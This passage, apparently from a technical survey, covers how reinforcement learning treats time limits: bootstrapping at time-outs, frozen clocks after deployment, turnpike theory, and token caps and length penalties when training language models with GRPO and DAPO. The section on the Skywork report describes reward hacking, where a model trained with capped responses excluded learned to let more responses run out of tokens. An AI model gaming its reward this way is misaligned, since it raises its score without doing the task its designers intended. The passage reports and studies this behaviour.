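The equivalence also requires that the agent can't influence when the episode ends. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the agent's state or actions. For example, if a designer ends episodes more often in difficult terrain and the algorithm scores those endings as terminal, the agent has a reason to avoid that terrain.

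### Where the estimate comes from

The bootstrapped treatment works only if the algorithm has a reasonable estimate of the value of the state at the cut-off. For example, a robot might move one cell along a corridor at every step, always starting at cell 0 and timing out at cell 300. No recorded step starts from cell 300, so an algorithm that stores values in a table never corrects the value of that cell. If that value started at zero, the bootstrapped treatment gives the same result as the terminal treatment. If it started at 500, the error adds about 25 points to the value of cell 0 and far more to the values of cells near the end.

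A neural network can estimate the value of cell 300 from similar states, but the estimate is a guess because the agent has never continued from that cell. The hopper is a favourable case because its stride repeats. Its pose at step 300 is much like its poses at step 100, and the algorithm has seen what follows those. If a task reaches new situations only after the limit, such as a battery that starts to fail after an hour, the learner has no similar experience to base an estimate on.

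Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied enough states that some begin where others were cut off. To make use of good value estimates, they also suggest ending an episode as soon as the agent enters a familiar state and using that state's estimated value for everything after it. The target is the same, even though this kind of ending is unrelated to time.

Pure Monte Carlo methods have no value estimate to add. If an episode stops early, the return they learn from lacks its last part, as when a language-model rollout reaches its token cap before earning any reward. One remedy is to keep the simulation running. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode from $T$ steps to

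$$T^{\text{ext}} = T + \frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

rounded up to a whole number, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\tau$ is the error that the designer will accept in the return from any step before $T$. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1 point, a 300-step episode has to run for 759 steps. This avoids relying on an estimate, but it more than doubles the amount of simulation and gives up some of the benefit of frequent resets.

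### How much does the choice matter in practice?

Opinions differ widely on how much the scoring of a time-out matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data. But a developer replying to *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*, a report on GitHub, wrote that, as far as they understood, correct handling does not usually make a significant difference.

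The largest study supports the developer. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies, including the hopper, while varying over 50 design choices. The treatment of time-outs had no visible effect on performance. They suggest this was because the 1,000-step limit was long, and advise that long limits need no special handling.

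The formula for the clockless estimate fits that explanation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps without a time limit. A limit of 1,000 steps reduces it only to 91, while a limit of 300 reduces it to 75 and the 50-step limit of Infinite Cube Pusher reduces it to 34. But the effect of a limit depends on how long it is relative to the horizon set by the discount factor. If the discount factor were 0.999, the same 1,000-step limit would cut the horizon from 1,000 steps to 500.

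Two other studies found an effect at the same time limit and discount factor. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) used TD3, an algorithm with a replay buffer, and averaged ten training runs per task. Bootstrapping at time-outs brought significant improvements, especially for the four-legged ant and the two-legged half-cheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the other bodies.

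In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. Episodes lasted 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and the robots had no clock. Bootstrapping at time-outs greatly reduced the error of the value function and raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground. The robots could also learn to walk without bootstrapping.

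The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps and averaged its score over all of training, including the early period when most bodies fall long before the limit. Rudin and colleagues used nearly 150 million steps in their main set-up, enough for time-outs to become the usual way for an episode to end. But this can't be the whole explanation. The half-cheetah has no fall condition, so all its episodes run to the limit, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues saw no effect there, while Reda and colleagues saw one of their largest.

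TD3's replay buffer could account for that difference, since it keeps outdated time-outs in the training data for longer. The studies also implemented the correction differently. Rudin and colleagues added the estimated future value to the last reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues set the last step's target to the current estimate, so the algorithm learned nothing directly from that step. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

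Poor performance on long runs can also have causes unrelated to the time limit. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) describes agents that choose how much effort to make at each stage of a career in which damage accumulates. Agents trained on 13-year and 49-year episodes usually settled on almost identical behaviour when tested over the full 49 years, and it was far from optimal. Someone who had tested only the 13-year group might have blamed the short episodes. The experiment compared episode lengths, not treatments of time-outs, but it shows why a test of either needs a comparison group trained at full length.

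Two ways of scoring a time-out may give equal results in ordinary test episodes and still differ when there is no deadline. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored their agents on total reward per episode in tasks that stop at 1,000 steps, so a fall at step 1,001 would not have lowered a policy's score. Tests that continue past the training limit are much rarer. According to *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), only two earlier empirical studies had examined the particular difficulties that tasks without an end pose for deep reinforcement learning.

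## What does a policy with a clock do when the deadline is removed?

A policy that receives the remaining time as an input still needs a value for that input when there is no deadline. The operator can let the clock run past zero, restart it every $T$ steps, freeze it at the full allowance, or remove it and retrain the policy. The same trained agent may walk into a trap under one setting and avoid it under another.

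### Four settings for the clock

Two toy problems from Pardo and colleagues show the differences. In the Last Moment problem, with a limit of ten steps, the agent stays in state A until the last step, when it jumps into the trap. In the gridworld, with a limit of three moves, the agent walks to a goal if it can reach one in time and otherwise stands still.

| Clock | Last Moment agent | Gridworld agent, more than three moves from both goals |
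|---|---|---|
| Runs past zero | Jumps on step 10 and stays trapped | Stands still for three steps, then acts on untrained values |
| Restarts every $T$ steps | Jumps on step 10 and stays trapped | Stands still forever |
| Frozen at $T$ | Never jumps | Stands still forever |
| Removed, with bootstrapped retraining | Never jumps | Walks to the large goal |

Once the clock passes zero, training no longer determines what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues gave the gridworld agent a separate table of values for each time step, so it has no table for zero moves left. The program might crash, or it might read a blank table in which all five actions tie. A neural network will accept any number as its clock input, but its response to one outside the training range is an extrapolation. If +1 stands for a full clock and −1 for an empty one, a hopper trained for 300 steps would receive −3 at step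 600. The hopper would rarely get that far, because its dive at step 300 would have ended the run.

Restarting the clock when it runs out is too late for the Last Moment agent, which has already jumped. Restarting it one step earlier would prevent the jump, because a clock that returns to 10 after nine steps never reaches 1. In the gridworld, an agent that has stood still for three steps is in the same cell when the clock restarts, so it stands still for the next three as well.

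Freezing the clock at 10 keeps the Last Moment agent in state A for a total of 0, the best result available without a deadline. The same setting fails in the gridworld. On a five-by-five grid, for example, every cell on the diagonal midway between the goals is four moves from both. The agent would earn 44.6 points by walking from there to the large goal, but it acts as if it always had three moves left, so it stays where it is.

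A full clock in mid-stride may also be an unfamiliar input. In training, the clock is full only at the start of an episode, when the hopper is standing, so training never covers this combination. Freezing the clock at 200 of 300 steps would avoid this problem, because the hopper is normally in mid-stride at that point.

Retraining gives the right policy in both problems, provided the designer also switches to the bootstrapped treatment, but it requires access to the training environment. The designer can't avoid retraining by deleting the clock from a trained network, because the network still needs a number for that input, and any constant freezes the clock at that value. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, a constant 0 means that half the time is left.

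### Putting an action off forever

A frozen clock prevents any action that the policy takes only near the deadline. This helps if the action is a jump into a trap, but not if it is the purpose of the task.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can claim a reward once, at any step. The reward at step $k$ is $(k-1)/k$, so it grows with every delay. Suppose the agent always plans over two steps, the current one and the next. At step 10 it can have 0.900 now or 0.909 at the next step, so it waits. At step 11 the choice is between 0.909 and 0.917, so it waits again. It never claims the reward, even though each delay from step 10 on would add less than 0.01. An agent with a real deadline would have claimed the reward on the last step.

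The policy's later actions don't match its plan. The plan to wait once and then claim depends on the horizon being one step shorter next time, but with a frozen clock it never is. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this *time inconsistency* and notes that it occurs with a sliding horizon of fixed size but not with a fixed lifetime. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulated agent that planned at every step to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave for a larger one, but never left. The cause in that case was hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the immediate future, and only one of the tested parameter values produced the behaviour.

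The gridworld agent avoids this kind of delay only because of its discount factor. Suppose it is two moves from the large goal and its clock always shows three. Moving toward the goal now is worth 47.5, while waiting one step first is worth 0.99 × 47.5 = 47.0, so it moves. Without discounting, the two options would be worth the same, and an agent that broke the tie by waiting would wait forever.

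Freezing the clock does no harm in some other problems. The asset seller from the section on deadlines refuses anything below about 74 when four more offers are to come. With the clock frozen there, the seller keeps that threshold, sells after about four offers on average, and receives about 87. For the driver in the queue of cars, nine slots from the exit, the clock must be frozen at a high enough value. At nine steps, the driver overtakes for the first three slots, then waits, and reaches the exit about 70% of the time. At 13 or more, the driver always waits and is certain to reach it.

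### Receding-horizon control

Control engineers deliberately use the equivalent of a frozen clock. In *receding-horizon control*, also known as model predictive control, a controller works out the best plan for the next $N$ steps, carries out only the first action, then observes the new state and plans $N$ steps ahead again. A policy found by backward induction does the same thing if its clock always shows $N$ steps left, except that it looks up the first action of the best $N$-step plan instead of calculating the plan each time.

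Some controllers carry out several actions before they plan again. This corresponds to a clock that runs down for a few steps and then restarts, like the ten-step clock that returned to 10 after nine steps.

*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate value function for each number of future steps, from 1 to a final horizon $H$. The function for $h$ steps bootstraps from the one for $h-1$, and the value for zero steps is zero. No function bootstraps from itself, which removes a feedback loop that can make ordinary methods unstable. The agent can then choose every action with the $H$-step function, which amounts to fixing its clock at $H$ steps remaining.

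If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the value of a policy over $h$ steps differs from its value with no time limit by at most

$$\left|v^h(s) - v(s)\right| \le \gamma^h \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible value is 100, and the difference is at most 4.9 for 300 steps and 0.004 for 1,000 steps. For the three-move gridworld, with rewards of up to 50, the limit is about 4,850, which is too large to be useful. Even a small limit does not ensure the same behaviour, because a small error can change which of two actions of nearly equal value the agent chooses, as it did for Hutter's agent. De Asis and colleagues acknowledge that a short final horizon may lead to poor choices.

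### Why long plans have similar middles

*Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) surveys a pattern in the best plans for many problems with a time limit. The best plan heads for the best steady state, stays near it for most of the available time, and may leave it toward the end. The name *turnpike* comes from a 1958 comparison with a long road trip, where the best route takes the fast toll road even if this adds distance at either end. The pattern had appeared earlier in economics, in work by Ramsey in 1928 and von Neumann in 1938.

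More exactly, a problem has a turnpike if, for any chosen tolerance, the number of steps that the best plan spends outside that distance from the steady state has an upper limit, and this limit is the same for every starting state and every plan length. Making the plan 1,000 steps longer therefore adds time near the steady state and hardly anything else. In a stronger version, the distance from the steady state at step $t$ of a $T$-step plan is at most

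$$C\left(\rho^{t} + \rho^{T-t}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is less than 1. If $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $T = 300$, the distance can be 0.35 at ten steps from either end, but only 0.005 at 50 steps from either end.

Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate this with a fishery. The objective rewards the catch, which is the density of fish times the fishing rate, and deducts smaller amounts for the fishing rate and the density. With their numbers, the fish population settles at a density of 5 if nobody fishes, and the best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. Shortly before the deadline, the best plan raises the fishing rate to its maximum of 5. Solving their equations shows that this last phase lasts 0.23 units of time and lowers the density to about 1.7, however long the plan is. If the deadline is then removed and fishing continues at the maximum rate, the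 density keeps falling and the fishery soon makes a loss.

A controller that replans continually never reaches the overfishing phase if its horizon is long enough. Each new plan still ends in overfishing, but the controller carries out only the beginning, which belongs to the approach or to the steady middle. With a horizon that long, the end of the plan has so little influence on the beginning that it can be calculated coarsely. Faulwasser and Grüne show this for a heating problem in which the controller carries out only the first 0.5 time units of each ten-unit plan. Calculating the rest coarsely makes that first part only slightly less accurate.

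### The conditions for a turnpike

Two conditions are enough for a turnpike. The system must be able to reach the steady state, or get close to it, from every starting state at a limited extra cost. In addition, time spent away from the steady state must cost more in the long run. Faulwasser and Grüne state the second condition, *strict dissipativity*, as an inequality:

$$S(x') - S(x) \le \ell(x,u) - \ell(\bar{x},\bar{u}) - \alpha(d)$$

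Here $\ell(x,u)$ is the cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$, $x'$ is the next state, and $\ell(\bar{x},\bar{u})$ is the cost of a step at the steady state. The quantity $S$ acts as a store that cannot fall below a fixed level, and $\alpha(d)$ is a penalty that grows with the distance $d$ from the steady state. A system can run at a lower cost than the steady state for a while by drawing down the store, as the fishery does when it depletes its fish, but not indefinitely.

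The proof is by contradiction. If the best plan spent more and more steps away from the steady state as the deadline moved further away, the penalties would add up without limit, and the store could offset only a fixed amount of them. A plan that goes to the steady state and stays there has only a limited extra cost, so for a distant enough deadline its total cost would be lower, and the first plan could not have been the best.

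The Last Moment problem meets both conditions if the agent starts in state A, where staying carries no penalty. The agent's best plan is to leave A only on the final step, so freezing the clock at any value of 2 or more is enough. In the gridworld, a three-move limit is too short. Every cell on the five-by-five grid except the small goal is within seven moves of the large goal, so an agent trained with a seven-move limit and its clock frozen at seven would walk to the large goal from any of them, just like the retrained agent.

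The conditions guarantee that some horizon is long enough, but a designer may not know how long that is. Hutter points out that looking about five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one.

### Giving the end of the plan a value

Plans leave the turnpike because of how they treat the final state. In the middle of the fishery plan, one more unit of density is worth about 1.27 in future earnings. At the deadline it is worth nothing, so the planner turns fish into income before then. If the planner credited the remaining fish at 1.27 per unit, they would have no reason to overfish at the end.

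Economic planners correct end effects in the same way, and turnpike theory adds a way to find the price, which is the value of an extra unit at the steady state. A planner has to know the steady state to calculate this price, and has to recalculate it if costs change. Bootstrapping at a time-out requires neither step.

Requiring a plan to end in a particular state can create its own end effect. In another version of the fishery, the best steady density is 3.64, but the plan has to finish at exactly 3. The best plan stays near 3.64 for most of the time, then moves to 3 just before the deadline.

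### A horizon that is never long enough

A longer horizon does not always solve the problem. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) discusses a system that can wait in one state, at a cost of 1 per step, or move into a two-step cycle. Entering the cycle also has a cost of 1, but the two steps of the cycle then have costs of 0 and 1.5, an average of 0.75 per step. The system should therefore enter the cycle immediately.

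| Planning horizon | Cost if it enters now | Cost if it waits one step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 steps | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 steps | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 steps | 4.0 | 5.0 |

With an odd horizon, waiting one step lowers the plan's total penalty by 0.5, because the plan then ends just after the step with no penalty instead of just after the one with a high penalty. A controller that carries out only the first action of each plan therefore waits, makes the same plan again, and never stops waiting. A horizon of 1,001 steps is no better than one of three, but every even horizon works. The results for steady states don't apply because the best long-run behaviour is a cycle, so the total penalty depends on where in the cycle the plan ends.

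One remedy is to carry out a full cycle of two actions before planning again. With this change, the controller waits once and then enters the cycle, but the designer must know the length of the best cycle. Schwenkel and colleagues instead propose giving later steps steadily less weight, so that step $k$ of an $N$-step plan, counting from zero, is weighted by $(N-k)/N$. With a horizon of three, entering now then costs 1.5 and waiting costs 1.67. They prove that, under versions of the two turnpike conditions adapted to cycles, the average cost comes as close to the optimum as desired when the horizon is long enough.

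Requiring each plan to end on the best cycle doesn't always solve the problem either. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) gives an example in which a simple version of this requirement leaves the system at its starting point, which can happen even with arbitrarily long horizons.

These examples matter for robots because a gait is also a cycle. The steady-state theory does not directly cover a hopper with a frozen clock, but the hopper would not necessarily stall. Pardo and colleagues tested long runs only with hoppers that had no clock.

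### Robots that outlast their training episodes

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* provides the clearest case of a frozen clock on a real robot. In training, the four-legged robot ANYmal had to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away by the end of a six-second episode.

The developers had to remove two kinds of deadline behaviour during training. If the reward period at the end of the episode was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment, which would have made a real robot crash. Lengthening the period to a full second made the robot stop at the target in a stable position. The robot also learned to stand still for most of the episode and then sprint. This improved its score because walking brought small penalties for effort, and discounting made later penalties count for less. To prevent this, the developers added a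 penalty for standing still more than half a metre from the target.

After training, the developers made the robot walk continuously so that they could measure its energy use. They kept the target 3 metres in front of it and held its remaining-time input constant. The robot walked 100 metres this way in simulation and 5 metres in reality, although it had never trained under these conditions. At one metre per second, 100 metres takes as long as about 17 training episodes. A smaller constant made the robot walk faster, and the developers used this to control it with a joystick. The joystick's direction set the direction of the target, and its displacement set the remaining time.

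The penalty for standing still was probably essential to this result. Without it, the robot might have learned to wait while it had time to spare, and then never set off when its clock was frozen with plenty of time left. The moving target also mattered because it kept the robot in the part of the task where walking was the right action, so the robot never had to decide what to do on arrival.

*Agile But Safe* (2024) describes a faster robot that had the same kind of clock and ran at up to 3.1 metres per second. Each training episode lasted a random time between seven and nine seconds. At every step, the developers rewarded the robot for running toward the goal or being at it, and penalized it for standing still far from the goal while facing the wrong way. These rewards and penalties created an incentive to set off early, whatever the clock showed. The robot could also follow goals that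 the operators changed during a run.

Policies without a clock are simpler to run for longer. Rudin and colleagues put theirs on a real ANYmal robot without further training, and it climbed and descended stairs. They attributed a loss of robustness to errors in the robot's map of the ground, a problem unrelated to the time limit, and limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

| Policy | Training episode | Treatment of time-outs | Use after training | Result |
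|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hopper (Pardo and colleagues) | 200 steps | Bootstrapped, no clock | 1,000,000 steps | Kept hopping |
| Infinite Cube Pusher (Pardo and colleagues) | 50 steps | Bootstrapped, no clock | 1,000 steps | Reached many more targets than with terminal treatment |
| ANYmal, following speed commands (Rudin and colleagues) | 20 seconds | Bootstrapped, no clock | Real robot, duration not reported | Handled stairs and obstacles |
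| ANYmal, walking to a target (*Advanced Skills*) | 6 seconds | Terminal, with clock | 100 m simulated and 5 m real, clock frozen | Walked continuously |

These cases show that policies trained in short episodes can still work for long periods, with or without a clock. They are weaker evidence about which method is better, because the robots had different tasks and rewards. All four tasks are also repetitive, which makes long use easier.

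### Distant goals and absent deadlines

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) addresses the related but separate question of whether a policy that has learned to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. The policy receives a goal as input, and a distant goal takes more steps to reach. A task without a deadline may have no goal to reach, and a policy that can reach distant goals may still act badly when its clock reaches zero.

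Myers and colleagues show that such generalization is possible in principle. Their policy always takes the action that most reduces an estimated distance to the goal. This distance may differ in each direction, but it must obey the triangle inequality, so going through an intermediate point is never shorter than going directly. Such a policy can choose the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint. If it acts optimally for every pair of points less than $c$ apart, it also does so for pairs up to $2c$ apart, then $4c$, and so on across the whole space.

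The gridworld agent with its clock frozen at three moves remaining would walk to a goal three moves away, but it won't take the first step toward one four moves away because the clock always shows too little time to reach it.

The proof assumes that the policy already acts optimally over short distances everywhere in the state space. It covers new combinations of familiar starting points and goals, but not states the policy has never visited. A policy that runs past its time limit can reach such states, as when the robot's battery starts to fail after an hour.

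Training on longer journeys instead can make a policy worse at reaching nearby goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) trained policies on recorded data with goals at various distances, then tested them all with a perfect planner that supplied only nearby subgoals. Policies that learned by imitation were much worse at reaching these subgoals if they had trained on distant ones. The decline was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning, and its size depended on the training objective.

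Zhou and colleagues explain that a distant goal contains less information about the next action. If a robot has to put three objects in place, it can do so in up to six orders, so the final arrangement is little help in predicting which object it should pick up first. The policies learned to rely more on the current state and less on the goal, even when the goal was close. Zhou and colleagues improved performance across a set of 16 tasks by training the policies to match how a short-distance policy responds to small changes in its input. The experiments varied the distance to the goal, not the length of an episode, so they do not show that longer episodes would harm a hopper policy or any other policy that doesn't take a goal as input.

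## What do length caps in training teach a language model?

A hopper earns reward at every step, so a time-out removes only the reward it would have earned later. A language model solving a mathematics problem usually earns nothing until it gives a final answer. If a token cap ends the rollout before the answer, the attempt earns nothing, however good the reasoning was. Developers cap rollouts largely because long ones make training expensive, and the finished model may be allowed far more tokens than it was in training.

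### No value function to fall back on

Bootstrapping could in principle handle a capped rollout. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, with no discounting, the value of an unfinished transcript is the probability that the model would answer correctly if it continued. A trainer that estimated this probability at 0.6 would score the rollout 0.6 at the cap.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models, has no such estimate. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, describe it as a variant of PPO without a value function. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each response,

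$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of the response more likely in future, and a negative one makes every token less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that problem. Lamb and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by $\sigma$, and the examples below do the same.

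The group mean estimates how well the model does from the start of a problem. It doesn't estimate the value of a particular transcript that has already reached 8,000 tokens, so there is no estimate to add when the cap cuts that transcript off.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. One response gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic error, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing 43 when it reached the cap. It had not made a wrong claim about the answer, and because the cap cut it off, nobody knows what it would have answered.

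Statisticians call such a record *censored*. The same thing happens in a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive, since the study shows only that they lived at least that long. Jiang and colleagues treat correct and incorrect completion as two competing events, either of which can end a response. When they fit their model, a capped response contributes only the probability of being unfinished at the cap. The chance of a correct answer within a budget of $B$ tokens is then

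$$P(\text{correct by } B) = P(\text{finished by } B) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished by } B)$$

Jiang and colleagues use these probabilities to choose a model and a token budget for each question, not to train a model. Compared with a strong reference, this cut the average cost by 53% under hypothetical token prices and lowered the rate of correct completion from 97.3% to 96.4%. Their predictions stop at the cap because there is no data from beyond it.

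A score of zero for an unfinished response is right if users will also cut the model off at 4,096 tokens, because the response is useless to them. If they will allow 32,000 tokens, zero may be badly wrong, but GRPO provides no better value to use instead.

### The substitutes

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one problem. Two are correct, two are wrong and four reach the cap without an answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantages depend on what the trainer does with the other four:

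| Treatment of a capped response | Correct | Wrong | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Score it −0.5 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Score it −1 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Leave it out of the mean and the update | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Leave it out of the update only | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

Giving a response zero because it hit the length cap treats the cutoff as a terminal state. For the hopper, this puts a wrong target on the last step, while the other 299 steps keep their rewards. But in GRPO, the resulting negative advantage applies to every token of the response, including thousands of tokens of sound reasoning.

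A score of −1 lowers the group's mean to −0.25, so a wrong answer now scores above average, and training makes wrong answers more likely. The model can improve its score by answering before the cap, even if the answer is a guess.

Leaving out capped responses is close to the bootstrapped treatment. Half of the finished responses in the example are correct. If the trainer gave each capped response a value of 0.5, the mean would be 0.5, the capped responses would have an advantage of zero, and the other advantages would match the fourth row. Excluding capped responses therefore amounts to assuming that they would have done as well as the finished ones. A real value function could use the transcript to give a lower value to a response that was making no progress. Under exclusion, a response heading for a wrong answer also does better by running out of tokens, since its advantage is then 0 instead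 of −0.5.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also did not train directly on timed-out steps, but those were only one step in 1,000, whereas excluding a capped rollout discards the whole rollout.

The remaining option is to let the work continue in a new context and reward the final outcome. This requires no estimate, but it loses part of the old transcript.

### What a model learns from a score of zero

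*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of handling responses that reach the length cap, scoring them as zero and excluding them. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. At first, about 40% of its responses reached the cap. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that valid reasoning can receive no reward when a response is cut off this way.

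By the formula above, a model can score better by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes. The Skywork model improved first by finishing more often. In the first 100 training steps, its overall accuracy rose because far fewer responses reached the cap, even though accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. That accuracy began to improve only afterward.

The developers then tried both kinds of exclusion in the table, using a similar 7-billion-parameter model. When they left capped responses out of both the mean and the update, the finished responses became more accurate, but more and more responses reached the cap and overall accuracy declined. They call this a form of reward hacking, in which the model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. We would expect this from the example, because wrong answers were penalized and reaching the cap was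 not. Leaving capped responses out of just the update gave results between those of this method and those of giving capped responses a score of zero.

When the developers raised the limit to 32,000 tokens for testing, all the treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. The zero score had the advantage of teaching the model to be brief. It cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 while keeping accuracy about where it was before training.

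That result covers problems the model could solve in fewer tokens than it had been using. Its responses averaged 5,400 tokens and used little of the extra room in the test, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that needs 30,000. When the developers later doubled the training cap to 16,000, responses grew longer and accuracy began to rise immediately. About 500 training steps later, it matched that of a model trained at 16,000 from the start. The shortening was therefore reversible, at least with more training.

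### Penalties for length

A trainer can also make the cap gradual. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, reduces the reward as a response approaches the maximum length. Lamb and colleagues give its formula for a response of length $L$, a maximum $L_{\max}$ and a soft window $L_s$:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_s \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_s) - L}{L_s} & L_{\max} - L_s < L \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

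For example, with a maximum of 16,000 tokens and a window of 4,000, a response of 12,000 tokens has no penalty, one of 14,000 loses 0.5 and one of 16,000 loses 1. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a response that runs out of tokens without answering scores −2. If the scores are rescaled so that a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the −2 becomes the −0.5 in the table of advantages.

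DAPO's length penalty is more like the 1-point penalty per move in Pardo and colleagues' gridworld than like any treatment of a time-out, because it penalizes the use of time. But the gridworld agent loses points from its first move, whereas a response under DAPO loses them only near the cap. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, DAPO's cap was about 16,000 tokens, and its training responses settled at about 5,000.

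The same form of penalty is still in use. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), which trains a model to search for information, gives the length penalty a weight of 0.05 and a correct answer a weight of 0.5, so the penalty is at most a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

Other recent models use blunter rules. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduces an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, trained at several levels of reasoning effort. Lamb and colleagues report that its developers trained a separate expert model for each level, applying the full penalty as soon as a run exceeded the limit, and then combined the experts into one model. In their own comparison, Lamb and colleagues represent this rule by giving a score of −1 to any run that exceeds its budget, even a successful one.

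*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists context lengths of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens for training five specialist models. Three of them were trained with a penalty on tool calls. For the search and tool-use models, the penalty applies only to correct rollouts. This encourages fewer calls in successful attempts without rewarding the model for giving up early, since a quick failure scores no better than a slow one.

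### Ten rewards for keeping to a budget

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, compared ten such rules. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent writes Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, and in BabyAI it moves through a gridworld described in text. The AppWorld budgets limited steps, tokens or calls to the apps, while the BabyAI budgets limited turns. Each policy handled one environment and one kind of budget.

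The prompt states the total budget for these policies, and a message after every turn gives the amount remaining. Each policy also trained on six budgets, ranging from 10 to 29 steps for the larger model on AppWorld, so it could learn to behave differently with a larger budget.

A run that stays within its budget scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, except under the two rules that apply a penalty from the first action. The table shows the scores for a run that uses one and a half times its budget. *Regret* is how far a method's rate of success within budget falls below the best rate among the ten methods at the same budget. It is given in percentage points, averaged over eight combinations of model size, environment and kind of budget.

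| Rule for exceeding the budget | Success | Failure | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty, plus a linear one for the size of the overrun | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |
| Let the run finish, score 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear penalty from the first action | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Curved penalty from the budget onwards | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Curved penalty from the first action | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
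| Exponentially smaller reward for success | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Let the run finish, score −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned penalty alone | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Stop the run at the budget | 0 | 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty past the budget, adapted from DAPO | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

Letting a run that exceeds its budget finish and then scoring it zero led to less than half the regret of stopping it at the budget (3.33 against 7.56), although both rules give the run the same score. Lamb and colleagues explain that the first rule keeps the actions taken after the budget runs out in the training data. If another run in the group succeeds within budget, the over-budget run has a negative advantage, so training discourages all its actions, including the late ones. Stopping the run makes training faster but removes those late actions from the data.

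This explanation is less convincing for step budgets than for other budgets. Once a run has used too many steps, its score is zero whatever it does next. In a plain policy-gradient update, the effects of these later actions cancel out on average and add only noise. With a token or call budget, however, the block of code that crosses the limit may have caused the overrun, and stopping the run just before that block removes the mistake from the data. Lamb and colleagues also discarded some of the negative examples before each update, which could prevent the effects of the later actions from cancelling out.

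Scoring every overrun −1 generally produced the best compliance, but regret was 6.00. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty makes a policy hesitant near the limit, so it gives up some successes to avoid overruns. The earlier group of eight shows how this could happen, since a run that fails within the limit gets a positive advantage when enough of the others exceed it.

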